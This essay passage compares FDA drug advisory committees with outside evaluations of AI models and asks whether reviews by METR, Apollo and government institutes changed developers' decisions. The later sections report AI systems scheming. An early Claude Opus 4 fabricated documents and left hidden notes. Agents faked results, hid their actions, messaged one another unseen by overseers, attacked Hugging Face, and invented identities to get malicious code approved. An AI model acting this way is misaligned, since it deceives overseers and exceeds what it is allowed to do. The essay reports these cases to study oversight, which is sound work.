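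Camara and Dupuis describe the difficulty. If the deciding body holds back any model with a forecast above 9.1%, a forecast of 20% keeps the model off the market, so nobody can score that forecast. The evaluator can therefore avoid the penalty by raising an alarm. Catastrophes are also too rare to test many forecasts. Even if each of 20 models had a 5% chance of causing one, there would be a 36% chance of none, so a forecaster who had said 1% every time could easily score better than one who had correctly said 5%.

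Evaluators could instead forecast outcomes that will become known whether or not the release goes ahead. They might estimate the chance that another team will find a universal jailbreak within a month, or that a certain kind of misbehaviour will turn up in internal use. This would test their judgment fairly often, though skill at such forecasts may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes.

For better feedback to help, people must also judge the evaluator's mistakes sensibly. If they always learned whether a flagged model had been safe, but blamed the evaluator as much for a false alarm as for a missed hazard, it would flag only models it thought more than 50% likely to be hazardous. In the release example, the deciding body loses 10 from a false alarm and 100 from a missed hazard. The evaluator would use the same cut-off as the deciding body only if people blamed it a tenth as much for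 a false alarm as for a missed hazard.

The main remedy for shared beliefs is to use evaluators with different outlooks. Someone who came to AI from hospital safety or bank supervision may ask questions that a team worried about losing control of AI wouldn't think of. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include such specialists and, where it matters, people who know the affected community. Camara and Dupuis add that competing experts can provide information about the truth even when one of them recommends inaction.

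Having several evaluators helps much less if they hear one another's conclusions before reaching their own. Evaluators can herd even when their outlooks differ, so they should submit their findings separately before any of them publishes. If they all depend on the developer for access, they may all be lenient, however much they disagree about AI.

An evaluator could also help with differing beliefs more simply, by reporting how strongly the test result points toward or away from a hazard separately from its own estimate of the danger. In the release example, a pass is 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for a hazardous one. The evaluator that started at 35% and the deciding body that started at 5% can agree on that figure, and the deciding body can apply it to its own starting estimate. This works less well for a broad judgment like METR's on Sol, which no single ratio can express.

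## What does the record of drug advisory committees show?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and it sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice first. Unlike AI evaluators, these committees have a public record of thousands of votes, which researchers have compared with the agency's decisions and with what later happened to the drugs.

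The FDA began consulting outsiders regularly in the 1960s, after a 1962 law required it to judge the effectiveness of new drugs as well as their safety. By 2023 it had 34 standing committees, 18 of them for human drugs (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023, *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*). Most members are physicians, researchers or statisticians. Permanent members generally serve for several years, while temporary members join particular meetings for their expertise (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). Patient and consumer representatives cast about 12% of the votes between 1997 and 2012.

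Committee members receive briefing documents from both the company and the FDA's reviewers two or three weeks before a meeting. At the meeting, both sides present their analysis and answer questions, and members of the public can speak for an hour in total. The committee then discusses the drug and votes on questions written by FDA staff. The FDA must publish the transcript but is free to decide against the committee's vote.

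### When the FDA asks for advice

The FDA mostly decides for itself when to consult a committee. Since 2007 it has had to either refer any drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or give the company a summary of its reasons for not doing so. Those reasons stay private if the drug isn't approved. An older regulation lists priorities for referral, such as drugs whose benefits only narrowly outweigh their risks and drugs that have caused major controversy, but in practice the list doesn't bind the agency.

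The political scientist Susan Moffitt found in 2010 that committees had reviewed 251 of the 571 new drugs (44%) that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2006. The share has varied a lot: Daval and Kesselheim cite 52% for 1999 and 24% for 2000 to mid-2006, and their own count is 59% for 2011 and 6% for 2021. The 2007 rule was in force throughout the decline from 2011 to 2021, so it did little to keep referrals up.

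The FDA tends to send its advisory committees the difficult drugs. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the agency, notes that observers often see it turn to a committee when a case is scientifically or politically hard. The committee may then supply knowledge that the FDA lacks, or it may mainly make an unpopular decision easier to defend.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA acted against the committee's advice 22% of the time. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that, of these disagreements, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 and more lenient in 21.

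*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 drug meetings from 2010 to 2021 and seems to show the opposite. The FDA more often approved a drug after an unfavourable vote than turned one down after a favourable vote. The paper's figures for new drugs show that the difference is mostly due to timing.

| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
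|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Unfavourable | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had gone against 30 committee votes, and in 22 of those cases (73%) it was stricter than the committee, almost the same proportion as Zhang and colleagues found. By 2022, it had approved most of the drugs it had held back and more of the drugs the committees had opposed, so in 20 of the 25 remaining disagreements the FDA had approved a drug against the committee's vote.

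Many of those 20 approvals came years after the vote, when the company may have had better evidence, so they weren't all cases of the FDA overruling its advisers. But the FDA didn't ask a committee about any of the 20 drugs again. It approved all six drugs that got a favourable second vote after an unfavourable first one.

Committees sometimes advised the FDA to wait for more evidence. In 2014, a committee voted 11 to 2 to delay approval of the cancer drug olaparib until results from a further trial were available, but the FDA approved it that year without them. After similar advice about a new use of pembrolizumab, another cancer drug, the FDA waited for the trial results but approved the use without showing them to the committee.

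The FDA seems slower to act on warnings about drugs already on sale. Zhang and colleagues counted 27 votes on safety measures such as new label warnings. The FDA departed from 13, usually by not taking the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time and studied a somewhat different period, found that it had followed 23 of 26.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

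The agreement rate of 86% after one year may overstate how much the FDA relies on its committees, because both usually favour approval and would sometimes agree by chance. If the FDA had approved the same number of drugs but chosen them at random, it would have matched the committees about 55% of the time.

Most of the rest could come from shared evidence. Suppose the trial data clearly support one verdict, and the committee and the FDA each reach it 93% of the time, with independent errors. They would agree 87% of the time even if the FDA never looked at the vote.

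Committee members also hear the FDA's opinion before they vote. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, scored the FDA reviewers' assessments as negative, neutral or positive. Members were 14 percentage points less likely to vote yes after a negative assessment than after a neutral one, and 18 points more likely after a positive one. Members may have followed the reviewers, or both may have reacted to the same strengths and weaknesses in the data. Either way, the committee's advice does not explain all of the agreement between its votes and the FDA's decisions.

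The FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority recommendations, according to figures cited in Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. This gap doesn't establish that committees influence the FDA either. A unanimous committee may be more persuasive, but committees are also more likely to be unanimous when the evidence is clear enough for the FDA to reach the same conclusion alone. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might arrange a committee to favour the decision it already wants.

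To measure the committees' influence properly, researchers would need something like random referral, in which the FDA consults committees on a random subset of difficult drugs and decides on the rest alone. None of these studies had that, so although they show that the FDA's final decisions rarely differ much from its advisers' recommendations, they don't show how many decisions the advisers changed.

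An advisory committee's vote can matter even when the FDA does not follow it. In 2020, ten members of a committee voted against the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, medical and legal experts protested, and it then failed in the US market. The public vote and discussion gave doctors and insurers an independent judgment to act on, though they could also read the weak trial results for themselves.

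### Safety problems and delay

If committees improve decisions, the drugs they review should cause fewer problems later than they would have without that review. Comparing them with other drugs is misleading, because the FDA refers the harder cases to committees. If referred drugs started with a 10% chance of a serious problem and the others with 4%, a committee that halved the risk would still leave the referred drugs with the worse record, at 5%.

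In a 2012 study of drugs approved between 1986 and 2009, Moffitt found that consulting a committee was associated with fewer safety problems after approval, but only when the committee had few or no conflicts of interest. That result is encouraging because committees tend to review the harder drugs, which would tend to hide any benefit. It is still a correlation, and the FDA may have found it easier to recruit members without conflicts for some kinds of drugs than for others.

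Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees announced and explained their votes one by one. Since then they have voted at the same time. Chan and Markou compared the two periods. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 (8.6%) from before the change later left the market over safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) from after it. Among those first sold without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

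Older drugs have had more time for safety problems to emerge, which exaggerates these differences. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant but the fall in withdrawals didn't. All the committees changed their voting method at once, so there was no comparison group. Congress also tightened the conflict-of-interest rules in 2007, after the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Better voting may have prevented some mistakes, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

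If a committee makes the opposite mistake, opposing a good drug that the FDA then rejects, the error stays hidden because patients never take the drug. A false alarm about an AI model stays hidden in the same way when the developer holds the model back.

There is less evidence on delay. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Much of that difference is probably due to weak applications that needed new trials rather than to the committee. To measure the delay caused by consultation, researchers would need to know how quickly the FDA would have decided without it.

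### Do committee members copy one another?

The FDA made the 2007 change because it worried that later voters were following earlier ones. The change also let researchers look for such herding. Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. When members voted in turn, 48% of the results were unanimous, compared with 29% when they voted simultaneously.

Votes may have been more unanimous in the earlier period because the drugs were easier to judge, rather than because members copied one another. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which each member has a private opinion of the drug, and some members also consider the votes already cast. They used votes cast at the same time to help estimate how accurate private opinions were, and the order of yes and no votes in the older meetings to estimate how many members were open to influence.

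Researchers estimated that when drug advisory committee members voted in turn, about half took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of votes differed from what the member would have chosen alone. Most members who considered earlier votes already agreed with them. On a panel of 13, roughly the average size, 9% is about one vote. One changed vote will rarely reverse the result, but it can make a divided committee look more certain than it is.

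Temporary members were more open to influence than permanent ones (55% versus 38%). Newham and Midjord also found that voting in turn was most harmful when members' private information was imprecise.

Chan and Markou think copying is only part of the explanation, because members who know they won't see anyone else's vote have more reason to use the discussion to find out what their colleagues think. Chan and Markou used transcripts of 563 meetings to measure how widely the words in each discussion ranged in meaning. Discussions became more varied after the change, members put more questions to one another by name, and speaking time was shared more equally. The greater variety accounted for about half of the fall in unanimous votes.

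That estimate holds only if nothing else changed both the discussions and the votes. If the FDA began to refer drugs that were more complicated, for example, members would have had more to discuss and more to disagree about. The two explanations could also both be true, and each is a reason to have members vote at the same time.

### Financial ties

The FDA can let an expert with a financial conflict take part by granting a waiver, which it must publish. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 and found that the effect of a financial tie depended on its type.

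| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, relative to a member with no ties |
|---|---|
| Only to the company whose drug is under review | 1.49 |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) |
| A seat on an advisory board for that company only | 4.97 |

If a member with no ties votes for the company 62% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 corresponds to voting for it about 71% of the time, and an odds ratio of 4.97 to about 89%. The ties may not have caused these votes. Companies are more likely to invite experts who already like their approach onto their advisory boards, and those experts might have voted the same way without the seat.

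Other studies found weaker effects. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) found a weak association between conflicts and votes in meetings from 2001 to 2004 and no effect on the overall results, according to Daval and Kesselheim. Cooper and Golec found that members with conflicts voted for approval 65% of the time and members without them 62%. These results are fairly consistent with Pham-Kanter's, because pooling all conflicts hides the stronger effect of ties to a single company, and a few biased votes seldom change the majority on a committee of a dozen people.

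Excluding everyone with a conflict also has drawbacks. A study of 16 meetings found that members who needed waivers had published slightly more and had slightly more experience than the others. Chan and Markou found that discussions were broader when some members had financial conflicts. But from 2012 to 2018, fewer than 1% of members took part under a waiver, so the FDA could evidently fill its committees with few such members.

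Conflict-of-interest rules focus less on the committee members who represent patients and consumers. Patient representatives had 26% to 54% higher odds of voting for approval than permanent experts without conflicts, while consumer representatives had 25% to 30% lower odds. Some of these representatives belong to advocacy groups that drug companies fund (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*). The voting figures don't show that this funding affects votes, because a patient who badly wants a treatment may favour approval without any such tie.

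### The FDA turns away from its committees

The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the FDA has since cut back much further. In 2025 it went against the committee in three of seven cases, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Between 2020 and 2024 it went against 16% of votes. Seven cases are too few to establish a change in attitude. If the FDA still had a 16% chance of going against each vote, it would go against three or more out of seven about 9% of the time.

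The fall in meetings is clearer. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that committee reviews of individual drugs were redundant and took a tremendous amount of work for both the company and the agency. He later seemed to back away from this view, and he left in November, but no drug committee met between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

A senior FDA official gave further reasons in March 2026, as reported in Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review*. The official said that meetings were slow and costly, that companies carefully chose and prepared the speakers, and that some members hadn't read the material. The official also complained that the FDA had historically granted many conflict-of-interest waivers, a complaint that fits the older record better than the years after 2012.

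The argument that committees are redundant is stronger, because advice that never changes a decision has no value as advice, but the high agreement rate doesn't prove it. Nobody knows what the FDA would have decided without the committees, so the rate doesn't show that they are influential either. Committees also inform people outside the agency. Moffitt notes that two committee meetings on rofecoxib led to the first popular press reports linking the drug to heart problems, before its withdrawal.

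The FDA tried a different format in 2025, holding "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Medical experts criticised both panels as one-sided, which matters because a panel whose members already agree can't warn the agency about an objection it has missed.

Earlier FDA leaders had objected to the vote itself. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, wanted fewer "gladiator votes", in which a meeting comes down to one yes-or-no question, and more attention to the discussion (Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* argues for keeping votes and defining when to hold them. A vote leaves out much of what members think, but it is harder for the agency to reinterpret afterwards than a discussion.

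When the cancer committee met again on April 30, 2026, it voted 6 to 3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant and 7 to 1 in favour of a new use for another of the company's drugs. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, thought members had fixated on whether camizestrant helped patients live longer, which the trial wasn't designed to establish (McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). Singh would have preferred a broader discussion of how to design such trials. A meeting before the company ran the trial might have been more useful.

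In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantial evidence that they were safe or effective, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). The vote was a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting. A public vote offers little protection if the government can choose members who share its view.

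It is hard to predict whether the committees will recover. In December the FDA again had an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, and some analysts expected no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

### What carries over to AI

Drug advisory committees have two advantages that most AI evaluators lack. First, a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA its trial data, and the FDA's staff analyse the data before the committee meets. An AI evaluator usually depends on the developer for its evidence, and often has no second analysis to compare with the developer's. Second, the FDA makes the final decision and, unlike an AI developer, doesn't profit from the sale.

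The FDA's agreement rates therefore can't be used to predict how often AI developers will follow outside advice. If developers agreed with their evaluators 88% of the time, that rate would be even harder to interpret, because a developer can often choose the evaluator as well as the question.

Committee members judge evidence that others produced, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. They don't test drugs themselves, so their record offers little evidence of how well outsiders would do at finding a jailbreak or measuring what a model can do. A drug also stays chemically the same after approval, while AI developers update their models often. Doctors report a drug's side effects for years, but a rare AI catastrophe may come without earlier, smaller harms that evaluators could learn from.

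The findings about voting should transfer better, because they concern how experts behave in groups. They support having evaluators of the same AI model submit their verdicts separately. The case is strongest when measurements are imprecise, because Newham and Midjord found that voting in turn did the most damage under those conditions. An evaluator could also publish how its own staff were divided. METR's reports usually give the organisation's overall judgment, so a reader can't tell whether the team was unanimous or split seven to five.

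Pham-Kanter's results suggest that evaluators who depend on a single developer deserve more suspicion than those who work for several, but the comparison with drug advisory committees isn't exact. A drug company may gain when the FDA rejects a competitor's product, so ties to both companies can pull an expert in opposite directions. If AI developers all want lenient evaluators, working for several of them would cancel out less of the bias.

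The fall in referrals is probably the most useful warning. The FDA is a public agency that is legally required to explain why it hasn't consulted a committee, yet it went from consulting committees on more than half of new drugs to consulting them on very few. An AI developer that consults evaluators voluntarily can stop more easily, and it has more to gain by stopping when it expects bad news. A rule set in advance for which models need outside review, and when an evaluator must review them again, would remove that choice.

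## Has outside review changed decisions about AI models?

Researchers can compare FDA committees' votes with the agency's decisions. But AI evaluators leave a much thinner record, consisting of their own reports, passages in developers' system cards, and companies' announcements about fixes. A review can have four kinds of effect: the evaluator finds a flaw, the developer fixes it, the developer revises a safety claim, or the developer changes or delays a release.

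In the documented cases, outside review fairly often led to fixes but rarely to revised safety claims. None of the best-documented cases clearly shows that an outside evaluator's advice stopped or delayed a launch the developer had already decided on. Most of the cases involve METR, Apollo Research or a government institute. Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, joined METR in one.

| What outsiders reviewed | Evaluator | Strongest effect on record | Main doubt |
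|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Apollo Research | Fix before release | Anthropic had noticed the same fault |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | CAISI | Fix after release | Too late to affect the launch |
| Test method for gpt-oss (2025) | METR and others | Changed test | Effect on the release unknown |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards (2026) | UK AISI | Fix before release | UK AISI couldn't test the final version |
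| Anthropic's February risk report (2026) | METR | Corrected claim | Review came after the model's release |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents (2026) | METR and Redwood Research | Fix | Evaluators hadn't verified it |
| Anthropic's August risk report (2026) | METR | Anthropic later changed its position | Anthropic gave its own reasons |

### Flaws found and fixed

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming and advised Anthropic not to release it, either publicly or inside the company. According to Anthropic's system card, published that May, the model had fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic blamed most of this on the model's excessive deference to its system prompt (the standing instructions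 a model receives before a user's question) and said it had fixed the problem before launch.

Anthropic did what Apollo advised, but it might have done so anyway, because developers release few of the early versions of a model they make and Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour. Apollo had no formal results for the final version, so the evidence that the correction worked came from Anthropic.

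Some changes are easier to attribute to outside testing by government institutes. In 2025, CAISI found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI reported in September that it had fixed both within one business day. CAISI found them after the product's release, so they did not affect the launch. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering changes. Also in September, Anthropic reported that a universal jailbreak found by the institutes had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack.

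OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but its examples show only that outsiders influenced its evaluations. Reviewers of gpt-oss got OpenAI to change how it retrained the model for its worst-case test. Biology experts who probed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 contributed to the overall assessment for each launch. OpenAI released all three, and it doesn't say what it would have decided without the outsiders.

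#### GPT-5.5

The most pointed criticism concerned GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. UK AISI considered it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. However, UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so it didn't confirm the fix.

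Shakeel Hashim argued in the Transformer article that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He also objected that the company was not obliged to listen to its testers. He accepted that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning accounts.

The complaint about the missing retest seems right, partly because even a short retest would have been informative. Suppose experts need 6 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak before the fix, and a good fix raises the average to 60 hours. If search times follow an exponential distribution, experts would find nothing in a 12-hour retest 82% of the time after a good fix, but only 14% of the time after a useless one. Twelve hours without a jailbreak would have multiplied the odds that the fix was good by about six.

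#### Inside OpenAI's monitoring

In a pilot in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. Over three weeks, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had verified this by October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

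### Revised safety claims

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the best-documented attempt to correct a safety claim, because METR published two versions of it. According to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR began on March 6, after Claude Opus 4.6 was on sale. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. On April 27 it delivered an original review of the report as it stood and an updated one that took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

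The main correction concerned the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic had followed up with the five employees who at first chose an answer other than "unlikely", but one never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees thought it unlikely and one gave no direct answer.

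METR rated this a significant issue in its original review. It also raised a minor issue, that Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest" when it described the improvements. The updated review removes both issues.

METR's larger objections are in both versions:

- The lowest answer on the survey was a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the risk could have been anywhere from 0 to 50%.
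- The survey's wording may have nudged staff towards answers that made the model look less capable.
- Anthropic argued only that the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could take over all the engineering and experiments, and speed up progress enormously, while people still chose the direction.

The review corrected how Anthropic reported its evidence but did not fix an argument that METR considered inadequate. METR recommends that readers use the original version. Both versions describe changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, so neither confirms that Anthropic made them.

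METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that Anthropic didn't have when it released the model. By late April, people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science, and METR had its own test results. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. If it had reviewed the report before launch, it might have objected, or at least asked for much more information.

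METR had followed a similar procedure in March with Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model. It reviewed the February 11 version and a revision it received on March 3, and it expected the public report to be updated to match the revision (METR, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic was willing to correct its safety claims when a reviewer pressed it, at least when the corrections didn't threaten the conclusion.

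#### The August risk report

The next report led to a more serious disagreement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for automating AI research. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company will reach this threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

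This threshold measures acceleration, which METR had said the February argument neglected. METR may have influenced the update, but Anthropic was already monitoring for signs of acceleration when METR began its review in March.

In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. An earlier version had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

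Given the timing, METR's review may have mattered, but there are other explanations. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On the day METR published its review, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat. A company about to sell shares also has a strong legal reason to tell investors about such things early.

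The new position doesn't seem to have delayed a release. In its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, but with much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi summarised METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

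METR similarly disputed part of Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk was low in its reviews of both reports on automated research. A developer can accept a verdict like that without changing its release plans.

### Reviewing companies instead of launches

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed companies over a set period instead of individual models at launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval for the non-public facts METR wanted to disclose, and published a joint report in May.

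METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong countermeasures. It expected them to become considerably more capable of this within months. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, they faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

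The companies had no right to approve the joint report as a whole, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. It is hard to tell whether the exercise changed what they did, because any advice specific to one company would have been in its private report.

Later events at OpenAI suggest that the warning was sound but insufficient. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that from May, OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another in different test environments without anyone noticing. In July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have tightened its monitoring after METR's assessment, but not enough to prevent this.

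METR planned to repeat its four-company risk assessment in late 2026. It now lists a second assessment, dated August to October 2026. Those dates match its study of research speed at Anthropic, so the second assessment appears to have covered one company in more depth instead of all four.

### Reviews that came late, were cut short or never happened

A launch schedule can prevent an outside evaluator from completing a review, as happened when Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card says Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests in late January. But the model remarked so frequently on probably being tested that Apollo doubted its behaviour was informative. Better experiments would have taken considerable time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model in early February. SecureBio had a milder version of this problem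 when it got less time than agreed with OpenAI's Astra.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can ask for an outside review of a risk report. The Trust hadn't asked for one for the August report, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic arranged METR's reviews, which appeared in October and November, when the models they covered were at least three months old.

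Government testers sometimes find serious problems only after release. In August 2026, UK AISI reported on tests of agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general release since July. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a fictional cybersecurity scenario, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* reported that UK AISI found no actual damage. Both companies' replies focused on how to test such agents safely, and the article mentioned no change to either model.

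The investigation of the Hugging Face attack came even later, after the harm was done. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigators to the week of the attack, although its agents had been breaking into systems for two months. METR's 91-page report was the most detailed public account of the attack. OpenAI published its own 38-page report at the same time, with a plan for stronger security. Outsiders can't tell which of the planned changes came from METR's work and which OpenAI would have made anyway.

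#### What did delay releases

The clearest delays and restrictions in 2026 had causes other than outside review. On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra might be its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It paused internal uses that didn't meet stricter security standards and delayed the public release. The Center for AI Safety attributes these decisions to OpenAI's own findings after the Hugging Face attack. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research were inside the company at the time, so they may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that they did.

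The US government prompted the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and issued the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These cases show that developers will hold back a finished model when they are alarmed by their own evidence or pressured by a government. They are weak evidence about what a developer would do if an evaluator with no legal power gave it the same warning.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

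Developers have a lot of control over which cases become public. In the sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, the assessor's work and the terms of the agreement both count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs written approval to publish. A developer is more likely to approve an account of a flaw it fixed than of one it ignored.

Suppose evaluators find 20 serious flaws, and developers fix 10 and ignore the rest. If the public learns about 8 of the fixed flaws and 2 of the ignored ones, developers will seem to have fixed 80% of the flaws when they fixed 50%.

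Outside review also looks less useful than it is because some of its effects go unrecorded. An engineer may fix a weakness during the week of testing, and neither the developer nor the evaluator may think the fix worth mentioning. A developer that expects a strict evaluator may also repair its safeguards beforehand, so the evaluator finds nothing and the review appears to have had no effect.

A developer might have fixed a flaw without outside review, so a published fix doesn't show that the review made a difference. If outside reviewers find 10 flaws, but the developer's own staff would have found 7 of them before launch, the review contributed only 3. Anthropic probably would have found the flaw in the early version of Claude Opus 4 on its own, since it had noticed the flaw too. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent are better evidence that outside review made a difference, because OpenAI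 had already released the product without finding them.

The number of reviews is also small. METR's *Featured Research* lists 12 evaluations of models in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026. If each had a one in ten chance of changing a release decision, there would still be a 28% chance that none of them did. METR also reached reassuring conclusions about models such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI had no adverse findings to act on in those cases. The lack of cancelled launches is therefore weak evidence about whether developers would listen to a clear warning.

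### Records that would allow a proper test

The most useful record would be of what the developer planned to do before the review. Before the evaluator reported, the developer could give a third party a written statement of whether it planned to release the model, when, and with which safeguards. Comparing that plan with the final decision would show how often reviews were followed by a change. If one review in ten changed the decision, it would take 29 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, so developers would probably have to pool their records.

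A developer could make a review look influential by writing down a reckless plan beforehand and then appearing to take advice. Internal launch schedules and minutes from before the review would make that harder. A dated log of the flaws the developer's staff had found would help separate their contribution from the evaluator's.

Four other records would fill most of the remaining gaps:

- A register of every review that started, including those that an evaluator declined or a company left. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* allowed companies to leave silently, so outsiders can't tell whether any did.
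- The evaluator's findings as it first delivered them, with any later changes marked. METR's two versions of its February review come close to this.
- A retest of each important fix by the evaluator that found the flaw.
- A log of serious incidents after release or during internal use. METR has asked companies to keep such logs and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst cases.

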